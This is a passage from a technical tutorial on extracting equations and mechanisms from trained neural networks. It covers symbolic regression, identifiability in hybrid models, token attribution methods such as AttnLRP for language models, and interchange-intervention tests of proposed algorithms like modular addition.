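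The same regression method failed when the researchers applied it to the full equations with the same limited data. That approach requires estimating the populations' rates of change directly from the measurements, which are too sparse for good estimates. A trained network can supply as many points as the regression needs. The regression also only has to find the part of the equations that the scientist hasn't already supplied.

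Known laws can also constrain the inside of a network. In *Identification of State Functions by Physically-Guided Neural Networks with Physically-Meaningful Internal Layers* (2020), Ayensa-Jiménez, Doweidar and colleagues assign some internal neurons to quantities that are hard to measure, such as the stresses in a material. Training penalises violations of known laws that connect these quantities, such as conservation of energy. Another part of the network learns the relation specific to the material. An analyst can then study that relation separately, using inputs and outputs with physical meaning.

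An equation extracted from a learned term is worth testing by putting it back into the full model and running the simulation. If the equation is slightly wrong at every moment, it may look fine on a plot of the term, but the simulation may drift away from the measurements over time. *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations* (2025) includes this step and treats the equation as a simplified version of what the network learned.

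### Rubber, gambles and learning from rewards

The list of rival forms can come from existing theory. In *Neural Networks as Physics-Consistent Surrogates* (2025), Pati and Mallikarjunaiah trained a network on simulated data for a rubber-like material. To find which material law it had learned, they fitted its stress-stretch curve to two standard laws, one with a single constant and one with two. Fitting produces constants for both laws, so the choice has to depend on the remaining errors, preferably at stretches that the fit didn't use.

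For a second material, whose stress depends on its earlier deformation, SHAP identified permanent deformation as the dominant feature. This helps determine which variables an equation should contain, but not whether the relationship between stress and permanent deformation is linear, has a threshold or takes some other form.

Psychologists have used networks to compare much broader families of theories. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices between two gambles in nearly 10,000 different problems. They considered theories in which the value of a gamble with payoffs xᵢ and probabilities pᵢ is

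V = Σ π(pᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

In expected utility theory, π(p) is p, so a network has to learn only the utility function u. In prospect theory, people distort probabilities, so a network has to learn π as well. A less restrictive model can assign each gamble any value, as long as that value doesn't depend on the other gamble. The least restrictive model evaluates both gambles together.

Each model adds one more kind of flexibility to test whether people's choices require it. The model that evaluated both gambles together predicted choices best, which suggests that the value people place on a gamble depends on the alternative. The researchers then found a simpler model with this property. It combines two utility functions and two probability functions, whose weights depend on the problem. A ranking of payoffs and probabilities by importance would not have shown that a gamble's value depends on the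 alternative.

Another strategy is to make the network so small that people can study all of it. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) models how individual animals and humans learn from rewards in six well-studied tasks. It uses recurrent networks, which update an internal state after every trial. Networks with only one to four units often predicted choices better than classical cognitive models, and about as well as much larger networks.

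If a network has a single unit, we can plot the change in its state after a reward against its state before the reward. In the simplest learning rule, the state moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward, so the plot is a straight line whose slope gives the learning rate. A curved line would mean that the learning rate depends on the current state. The plot can therefore test a theory and suggest how to change it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Mechanics* (Koeppe, Selzer and colleagues, 2021) applies a related idea to larger recurrent networks. It reduces their internal states to a few main components and compares these with known solutions of material laws.

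### Missing forms and misleading fits

If the right form isn't on the list, the search usually returns the closest substitute. Irwin and colleagues gave eight symbolic regression programs 1,101 exact values of the Fresnel integral, a function that no finite formula in sines, exponentials and logarithms can express. Seven returned a formula, and six of these fitted the data to within 3.4%. But all seven were wrong by 27% to 167% a short distance beyond the data.

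Irwin and colleagues changed the question. They asked which linear differential equation the values obey, and the answer has only three terms:

x C‴(x) − C″(x) + π²x³ C′(x) = 0

From this equation, their program could identify the function. The first step of the procedure, naming the unknown relation, can thus determine whether the search can succeed at all. The choice of variables matters in the same way. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) notes that symbolic regression still depends on experts to prepare the data, especially to choose the coordinate system.

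Structural tests can work even when the list of candidate functions is incomplete. Udrescu and colleagues describe a formula containing tanh, which their program didn't have among its building blocks. The program correctly separated the variable inside tanh from most of the others but didn't identify the function in the time allowed. An analyst might well have recognised it from a plot of the separated piece.

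An equation can also fit the data well but describe the wrong mechanism. *SysBio-SR* (Rao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested symbolic regression on biological systems whose reactions are known from the literature. In one system, two programs both predicted almost perfectly how the quantities changed over time, even from new starting values. But when the reactions in their equations were compared with the true ones, the programs had F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.43. An F1 score of 1 means that a program found all the true reactions and added no false ones.

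Across the 161 systems suitable for this comparison, the best program's average F1 was only 0.447. It did best on mass-action reactions, whose rate is proportional to the product of the quantities involved. On two more complicated rate laws, Michaelis–Menten and Hill, it scored only 0.059 and 0.025, even though its list of candidates included both. The other two programs scored zero on these laws because their lists didn't include them.

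Different rate laws can look alike over part of their range. Under a Michaelis–Menten law, the rate levels off as the concentration s rises, for example as 10s/(10 + s). At a concentration of 0.1, this gives 0.099, almost the same as the 0.1 given by a rate equal to s. At a concentration of 10, the Michaelis–Menten rate is 5 and the other is 10. Rao and colleagues gave each program only one trajectory per system and acknowledge that this may cover too little of the range to distinguish the mechanisms. An experimenter who knows the two candidates can choose a starting concentration at which they differ.

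The drag example has the same problem. The values 0.8 and 3.2 also fit the exponential law D = 0.4(3^(v/2) − 1). At 3 metres per second, the square law gives 1.8 newtons and the exponential law gives 1.68, which a slightly inaccurate network might not distinguish. A long fall would make the difference clearer. A 1-kilogram object speeds up until the drag equals its weight of about 9.8 newtons, so its speed levels off at 7 metres per second under the square law and at 5.9 under the exponential law.

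When the data don't rule out all but one functional form, it is better to report all the forms that remain. *Bayesian Inference for Missing Physics* (2026) uses a version of symbolic regression that explores many possible structures for the unknown term, which can show whether one clearly stands out.

### Limits of the data

The same fall shows why a learned term may be useless outside the range of the data. If the square law is right and every experiment starts from rest, the data contain no speeds above 7 metres per second, so the network's value for the drag at 10 metres per second is a guess. To measure the drag at that speed, we could drop a heavier object of the same shape or throw the original one downwards. A formula extracted from the network has the same limit, although it may look more trustworthy. Udrescu and colleagues warn that people may trust such formulas too much when applying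 them to untested conditions.

Some questions have no answer even with unlimited data from the whole range. Suppose that the falling object also experiences a resistance proportional to its speed, with an unknown constant c:

m dv/dt = mg − cv − D(v)

If the total resistance is 0.5v + 0.2v², training could end with c = 0.5 and D = 0.2v², or with c = 0 and D = 0.5v + 0.2v². Both describe the same motion. But the exponent calculated from D at 2 and 4 metres per second is 2 in the first case and about 1.5 in the second.

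*Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (Loman, Browning and Baker, 2026) proves that whenever an equation for one quantity adds an unknown function of that quantity to a known term with an unknown constant, the data determine only the sum. The function can absorb any change in the constant, so neither noise-free measurements nor a larger network can separate the two.

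The result also applies to the predator equation if the death rate is unknown, because the network representing the interaction takes the number of predators as an input and can absorb part of the death term. The complete right-hand side is still determined. An analyst should therefore add the known and learned terms before looking for a formula, or measure the death rate separately.

Loman and colleagues show that when every equation in a hybrid model contains both an unknown constant and an unknown function of all the variables, the model is equivalent to one in which networks replace the equations entirely, so the known terms contribute nothing. In other models, the structure of the equations allows the parts to be separated. For an oscillator, for instance, an unknown force that depends only on position can absorb an unknown spring constant, but not a damping term that depends on speed.

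The earlier study *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (Loman and Baker, 2025) also found that replacing part of a known model with a network sometimes makes remarkably little difference to what the data can determine. Before training, it is therefore worth checking whether one term in the particular model could cancel a change in another.

### Starting without a hypothesis

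The main drawback of a targeted question is that an analyst has to think of it, but can run SHAP or LRP without a hypothesis. With hundreds of features, the analyst may not even know which ones belong in the equation.

Structural tests are a compromise because they assume a type of structure but no particular formula. AI Feynman tries its symmetry tests on every pair of variables without any suggestion from the user. This works well for ten variables but not for hundreds. The number of ways to divide variables into two groups rises from 3 for three variables to 524,287 for 20. An attribution can help by producing a shortlist of candidates to test.

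Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) used attribution this way in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*. They studied networks trained to reproduce retinal cells' responses to natural scenes. These networks also reproduced several known responses to artificial stimuli, including a burst of activity when a regular series of flashes stops. The researchers wanted to know how the networks produced this burst and three other responses.

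They applied an attribution method to the networks' internal units instead of the pixels, to find which units contributed most to each response. They then reduced each network to a much simpler circuit of those units and examined how its parts worked together. The resulting mechanisms were consistent with earlier research on the retina, and the one for the missing flash led to a new hypothesis that experimenters can test on real cells.

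In this study, attribution reduced a large network to something small enough to ask precise questions about, and the explanation came from the circuit. The shortlist needs checking, because a feature whose effects cancel can have an attribution of zero. Before dropping the low-ranked features, an analyst can vary them, separately and together, while holding the others fixed. If the output changes by more than the error allowed in the final equation, some of them should go back on the list.

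Hypothesizing a functional form is worth the effort when the relation involves few variables, theory suggests some candidates, and a wrong form would lead to wrong predictions. The drag example meets all three conditions, and a few runs are enough to find the exponent. An image classifier that takes thousands of pixels as input probably has no short formula, so testing particular edits to the picture is more practical.

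## Asking about language models: token attributions and tests of a proposed algorithm

A language model is at least as hard to reduce to a short formula as an image classifier, but some of its tasks, such as adding two numbers, have known algorithms. Attributions can help show which parts of a text affected an output. To test whether the network uses a particular algorithm, we have to intervene on its internal values.

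### One score per generated token

The features of a language model are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, usually a network called a transformer, turns each token into a list of numbers (its embedding) and updates these lists over many layers. It then computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An answer of 200 tokens has 200 outputs to explain. Gradients and relevances are computed for each number in an embedding, so programs add them up to get one attribution per token.

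To explain a whole generated passage, we need a different score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses the probability that the model generates the entire passage. It defines a source, such as a sentence in a document, as influential if removing it substantially changes this probability. Measuring this requires running the model once per removal, which takes a lot of compute for long prompts.

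Attention weights require no extra computation, because the model already produces them when it runs. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head updates a token with a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones. The weights show where a head gets its information, but not what later layers do with it. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a model reported the distances of a player's field goals. One head put high weights on those distances in the source text, while two others put high weights on seemingly unrelated words.

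They therefore removed random parts of many training texts and used the effects to learn how much to rely on each attention head. On new texts, a weighted sum of the attention weights did about as well as methods that repeat the removals many times for each text, and it took far less computation.

### Passing relevance through attention

The usual LRP rules divide a sum whose weights are fixed after training. An attention head computes its weights from the text, so it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for this and for the other operations that transformers add:

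| Operation | What it does | AttnLRP rule |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Multiplies an attention weight by a token's value | Each factor gets half the relevance |
| Softmax | Turns raw scores zᵢ into weights aᵢ that add up to 1 | zᵢ gets zᵢ · (Rᵢ − aᵢ · ΣR), where Rᵢ is the relevance of aᵢ |
| Normalisation | Rescales a token's numbers to a standard size | Relevance passes through unchanged |

The equal split is the Shapley value of a product with a baseline of zero. The softmax rule comes from a Taylor expansion. For normalisation, Achtibat and colleagues use zero as the reference point, because an expansion at the actual input would assign nearly all the relevance to a constant term.

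Suppose an attention head has raw scores of 1.1 and 0 for two tokens, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the tokens' values are 4 and 2, the output is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. AttnLRP assigns 1.5 and 0.25 to the values and the same amounts to the weights. The softmax rule then passes 1.1 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1.75) ≈ 0.21 to the first raw score and nothing to the second. A constant term absorbs most of the 1.75 assigned to the weights, so the token attributions need not add up to the logit.

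CP-LRP, an earlier method, treats the attention weights as constants and passes the whole 3.5 to the values, splitting it into 3 and 0.5. It ignores why the head attended to a token.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by replacing tokens in order of relevance. They measured the area between two curves, one for replacing the most relevant tokens first and one for replacing the least relevant first. On film reviews classified by LLaMA 2-7b, the area was 2.50 for AttnLRP, 1.72 for CP-LRP and 1.23 for integrated gradients. In a question-answering test with Mixtral 8x7b, the token ranked most relevant by AttnLRP was part of the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP.

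*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite ranking from a different test. The researchers removed one token at a time from texts classified by BERT, an older language model, and found that the effects correlated better with CP-LRP's scores than with AttnLRP's. Treating the attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers. They suspect that AttnLRP's softmax rule is responsible, partly because a softmax gives equal weights even when there is no evidence for any token, and AttnLRP then spreads relevance over all of them. Which method is more faithful therefore depends on whether we want to predict the effect of removing one token or many.

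You et al. also proved that AttnLRP's product rule shares a flaw with DeepSHAP, in that the attributions for a product of three numbers depend on which two the program multiplies first.

Transformers receive information about each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods also ignored the relevance of this information, which violates conservation.

### What it means to remove a token

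Computing Shapley values requires a model's output when some tokens are missing, and text has no obvious equivalent of replacing a missing income with the average. In "The film was not bad", deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing it with a placeholder marks where a word is missing. One can also set its embedding to zero, or leave the token in place and suppress other tokens' attention to it. These choices define different value functions, so they can give "not" different attributions.

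Most ways of removing a token also produce inputs unlike the training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, which they trained to reconstruct texts with randomly masked tokens. Its training inputs already include masked tokens, which give no information about what was at that position. If such a model fits its data well, its probabilities for a partly masked text approximate an average over what the hidden tokens could have been. Shapley values computed from these probabilities are therefore close to conditional Shapley values, and can credit a word merely because it helps predict another.

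This solution requires training a new model. Steerling-8B, which also has other interpretability constraints, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

Computing time is the other obstacle. Achtibat and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on image models but not on large language models, because it would have taken too much computing time. Treating whole sentences as features reduces the computation, since ten sentences form only 1,024 subsets.

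### Why a wrong token scored higher

To debug a model, it is often more useful to ask why it produced a wrong token instead of a right one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to divide the difference between the two tokens' logits among the input tokens. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. They studied small open models, mainly versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on four standard benchmarks:

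| Benchmark | Task | Average input length | Failures | Failures with a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 54 tokens | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 12,374 tokens | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 116 tokens | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 169 tokens | 270 | 19.6% |

For each failure, the researchers used four language models to propose the first token where the output went wrong, and people checked the proposals. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that would have led to a correct answer. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which means the model gave the wrong token more than 2.7 times the probability of the alternative.

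Most failures didn't meet these conditions. On IFEval and GAIA2, the researchers excluded about two thirds because they found no suitable alternative. On EvalPlus, they excluded 43% because they couldn't identify the first wrong token. The findings therefore apply to errors that changing one token can fix, and probably not to errors that come from a bad plan or a missing ability.

On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap alone suggested a cause in most of the usable cases. The most common pattern was too little relevance on a word that mattered. In one example, the user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction clearly counted against the comma in the 4-billion-parameter version, but not in the smallest model.

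Another pattern was too much relevance on an irrelevant token. In a coding task, the model started a loop at `a` instead of at the smaller of `a` and `b`, and the heatmap showed high relevance for `(a` in the prompt.

Attribution was least useful in mathematics, where many failures remained unexplained. After writing that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4, a model continued with the digit 0 instead of 1. Explaining this error requires knowing how the network calculated the power, which relevance scores for the tokens in the problem can't show.

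Even the apparent successes depend on judgement, because "too little relevance" means less than the annotator expected. Before discussing their definitions, the two annotators agreed on whether attribution explained a failure in 71% of cases on IFEval, 50% on MATH and 47% on EvalPlus. Afterwards, they agreed in 88% of cases on EvalPlus. One could test the comma example directly by deleting the instruction and measuring whether the logit difference changes.

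In 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's top choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient, which failed to displace the wrong token in 3.3% of cases. The masked tokens evidently affected the output, but the test didn't require the right token to become the top choice, and the researchers didn't report how many random tokens they would have had to mask for the same result.

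They also ran larger models on the IFEval examples that the smallest model failed. Total relevance moved towards the right token, which they interpret as evidence of genuine improvement. I find this unconvincing, because the relevances divide up the logit difference, so their total will usually change sign when a larger model corrects the error. The change in the instruction's share is more informative. On average, the instruction counted against the wrong token in the larger models but not in the smallest.

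The heatmaps also leave out the marker at the beginning of the text, which often receives very high relevance regardless of the text's content. In one failure on a mathematics problem, a more detailed analysis traced the wrong choice mostly to that marker and hardly at all to the preceding reasoning.

### Attribution to parts inside the network

That more detailed analysis used an attribution graph, which shows how contributions flow between internal values. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built such graphs from internal features. Researchers get these features by training an additional network that re-expresses a layer's computation with many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Tan and colleagues note that the method takes a lot of computing and expert work, is usually limited to short prompts and requires new features for every model.

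Their own graphs use coarser nodes, each representing the complete internal state of one token at one layer. They obtain the connections from AttnLRP and process several nodes in one backward pass. Processing 16 nodes at once cut the time for a 63-token input from 0.26 to 0.02 seconds.

In one case, a model had to repeat a request and then give a name in double angle brackets, but after repeating the request it wrote "First". The heatmap showed strong relevance for the brackets, so it didn't explain the error. The graph showed that the brackets' relevance rose sharply at layer 16, but "First" contributed more in later layers. This shows in which layers the wrong token gained its lead, but not what those layers computed. When Tan and colleagues tried to group 23 graphs by type of failure, they found no clearly separate groups.

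In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) made attribution to internal parts faster by scoring all attention heads and neurons with one forward and one backward pass. They also tested the method on input tokens by setting the embeddings of either the top-ranked tokens or all the others to zero. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it had the best combined score on all three datasets, though the comparison didn't include AttnLRP. Its lead over averaging the attention weights was small for reading comprehension (74.8 against 72.4) but large for film reviews (30.2 against 11.5).

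Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the scores from interventions. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose at random how many parts of the network to keep.
2. Run the model with the highest-scoring parts intact and the others moved towards their values for a different input.
3. Adjust the scores so that the output stays closer to the original answer.

The method produces a single ranking, so the best 10 parts are always among the best 20. It can also rank the weight changes that fine-tuning made to a model. Because the method doesn't divide the output into shares, Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about complete and linear methods doesn't apply to it.

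Matryoshka Attribution has the highest score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 5.6, and the next method has 1.95. The score averages how much of the logit difference between two answers remains when only the top-ranked parts are intact. A score of 1 means the difference is the same as in the full model, so 5.6 means that the selected parts favour the answer far more strongly than the whole network does, presumably because the selection leaves out parts that oppose it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score can exceed 1 and propose a second measure, based on how often the original answer still outscores the alternative.

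This ranking identifies parts that matter for a task, but it doesn't tell us what they calculate.

### Addition on a clock

To find out what a network calculates, we can propose an algorithm and test whether the network uses it. The best-known example is modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 when they reach a limit, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 7 is 3.

Attribution helps little here. Suppose the output is 1 if the network answers 3 and 0 otherwise. This output averages 1/12 over all pairs of numbers, and it still averages 1/12 if we fix only the 8 or only the 7. The interventional Shapley values of the 8 and the 7 are therefore 11/24 each for every network that always answers correctly, even one that has memorised a table of answers.

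Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that small transformers had learned for this task. On a 12-hour clock, it would work like this:

1. Represent 8 as an angle of 240° and 7 as an angle of 210°.
2. Combine the two into their sum, 450°, which is the same direction as 90°.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of its distance from 90°. The answer 3 gets a score of 1, while 2 and 4 get 0.87.

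With more numbers on the clock, neighbouring answers get almost equal scores, so the networks use several frequencies, like hands that turn at different speeds. If another hand turns five times as fast, the neighbours of the right answer are 150° away from it and score −0.87.

Nanda and colleagues found evidence for this algorithm in the weights and activations, and confirmed it by removing frequency components from the network's internal values. They could then follow how it developed during training. These networks first memorise the training examples and only much later answer new ones correctly. The algorithm had been growing stronger gradually before this change, which looks sudden.

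Later in 2023, researchers found an alternative to the Clock algorithm and called it Pizza. Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 8 and 7, the midpoint lies in the direction of 225°, and doubling this angle gives 450° again. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), training settings can determine which kind of mechanism a network learns.

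Both algorithms put numbers on a circle, so finding a circle doesn't distinguish them. A better test compares sums with the same answer, such as 6 + 6 and 9 + 3. The Clock treats them alike. Pizza uses the direction of the midpoint between the two numbers, but 9 and 3 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A network that uses Pizza must rely on other frequencies for 9 + 3.

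### Addition in larger language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock in three general-purpose language models doing ordinary addition of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the 10,000 problems, Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B solved 98.0%.

They first proposed a form for how the models represent a number a:

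h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here h(a) is the model's internal state at that number and C is a matrix fitted to the data. The linear term and the circles together form a generalised helix. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out when the researchers looked for frequencies in GPT-J's states. They added 100 because it also had a large magnitude and because people write numbers in base 10.

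A good fit would show only that the states contain this pattern, so they tested whether the model uses it. They ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, replaced the state at that number with the helix fitted for the original number, and measured how much this raised the logit of the original answer. For comparison, they inserted the actual state, its nine main directions of variation (principal components) and a polynomial in a with as many terms as the helix. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

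| Task | Actual state | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a · 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

For addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the actual state, compared with 37% for the polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the form is not flexible enough to fit just any data. Removing the helix from the state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state.

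On three of the other tasks, the principal components did better than the helix, so the state must contain useful information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture. For division by 5, the helix did no better than the polynomial.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Some attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later ones turn it into the answer's logit. The researchers also fitted formulas with the same periods to the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total. With these fitted inputs, the model achieved roughly 75% of its performance with the actual ones.

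Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but the Pizza algorithm would also produce a circular representation of the sum. The experiments therefore support the helix more strongly than the Clock. Other researchers have argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each implemented by particular neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses together, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect.

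### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a general framework for such tests. It treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as chains of causes, and asks whether they respond in the same way when we change corresponding steps. Arora and colleagues trace it to work by Geiger and others from 2020 onwards. The basic test is an interchange intervention:

1. State the algorithm and its intermediate variables.
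2. Say which part of the network is supposed to hold each variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, and copy that part's value from one run into the other.
4. Make the same exchange in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

For example, suppose we think the bank's network first calculates the capped income after living costs, M = min(I − C, 10), then subtracts the debt repayments. M is 10 for the refused applicant and 8 for the average one. If we copy the 8 into the refused applicant's run, the algorithm gives a score of 8 − 12 = −4. If the network stores M where we proposed, it will also give −4.

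Another network might calculate min(I − C − D, 10 − D). It gives every applicant the same score as the first network, but neither of its two intermediate values is M. These values are 2 and −2 for the refused applicant, and 3 and 5 for the average one. Copying the average applicant's first value into the refused applicant's calculation leaves the score at −2. Copying the second gives 2, and copying both gives 3. None of these changes produces −4, although attributions based only on the scores would be identical for the two networks.

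The test result also depends on what we count as a part of the network. In the second network, the difference between the two intermediate values is I − C − 10, which doesn't depend on debt. If we copy this difference and leave 10 − D unchanged, the score becomes −4 after all. An analyst who searches many combinations of neurons is more likely to find a match, so they need to check it on inputs they didn't use in the search.

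In real networks, the network's output usually matches the algorithm's prediction for only some of the exchanges. A match of 90% may mean that the algorithm is right for most inputs, that it is a rough version of the real one, or that the test was too easy. For example, copying I − C − D alone leaves the score at −2 instead of the predicted −4, but both scores mean a refusal, so the wrong prediction counts as a match if we compare only the bank's decisions. We should therefore choose pairs of inputs for which the proposed algorithm and its rivals predict different outputs, and report how often each rival matches.

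Looking at where the mismatches occur also helps. If a proposed addition algorithm fails mainly on sums that involve carrying, we can limit the claim to the other sums or revise the algorithm. If the failures are scattered, another mechanism may be contributing throughout. The intervention itself could also be causing them, because a copied value can put the network into a state that no real input would produce.

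Even a complete match doesn't show how the network calculates each step. Clock and Pizza would both pass a test that exchanges only the final angle on the clock, since both end with that angle. To tell them apart, we have to intervene at an earlier step, where only one of them has a midpoint.
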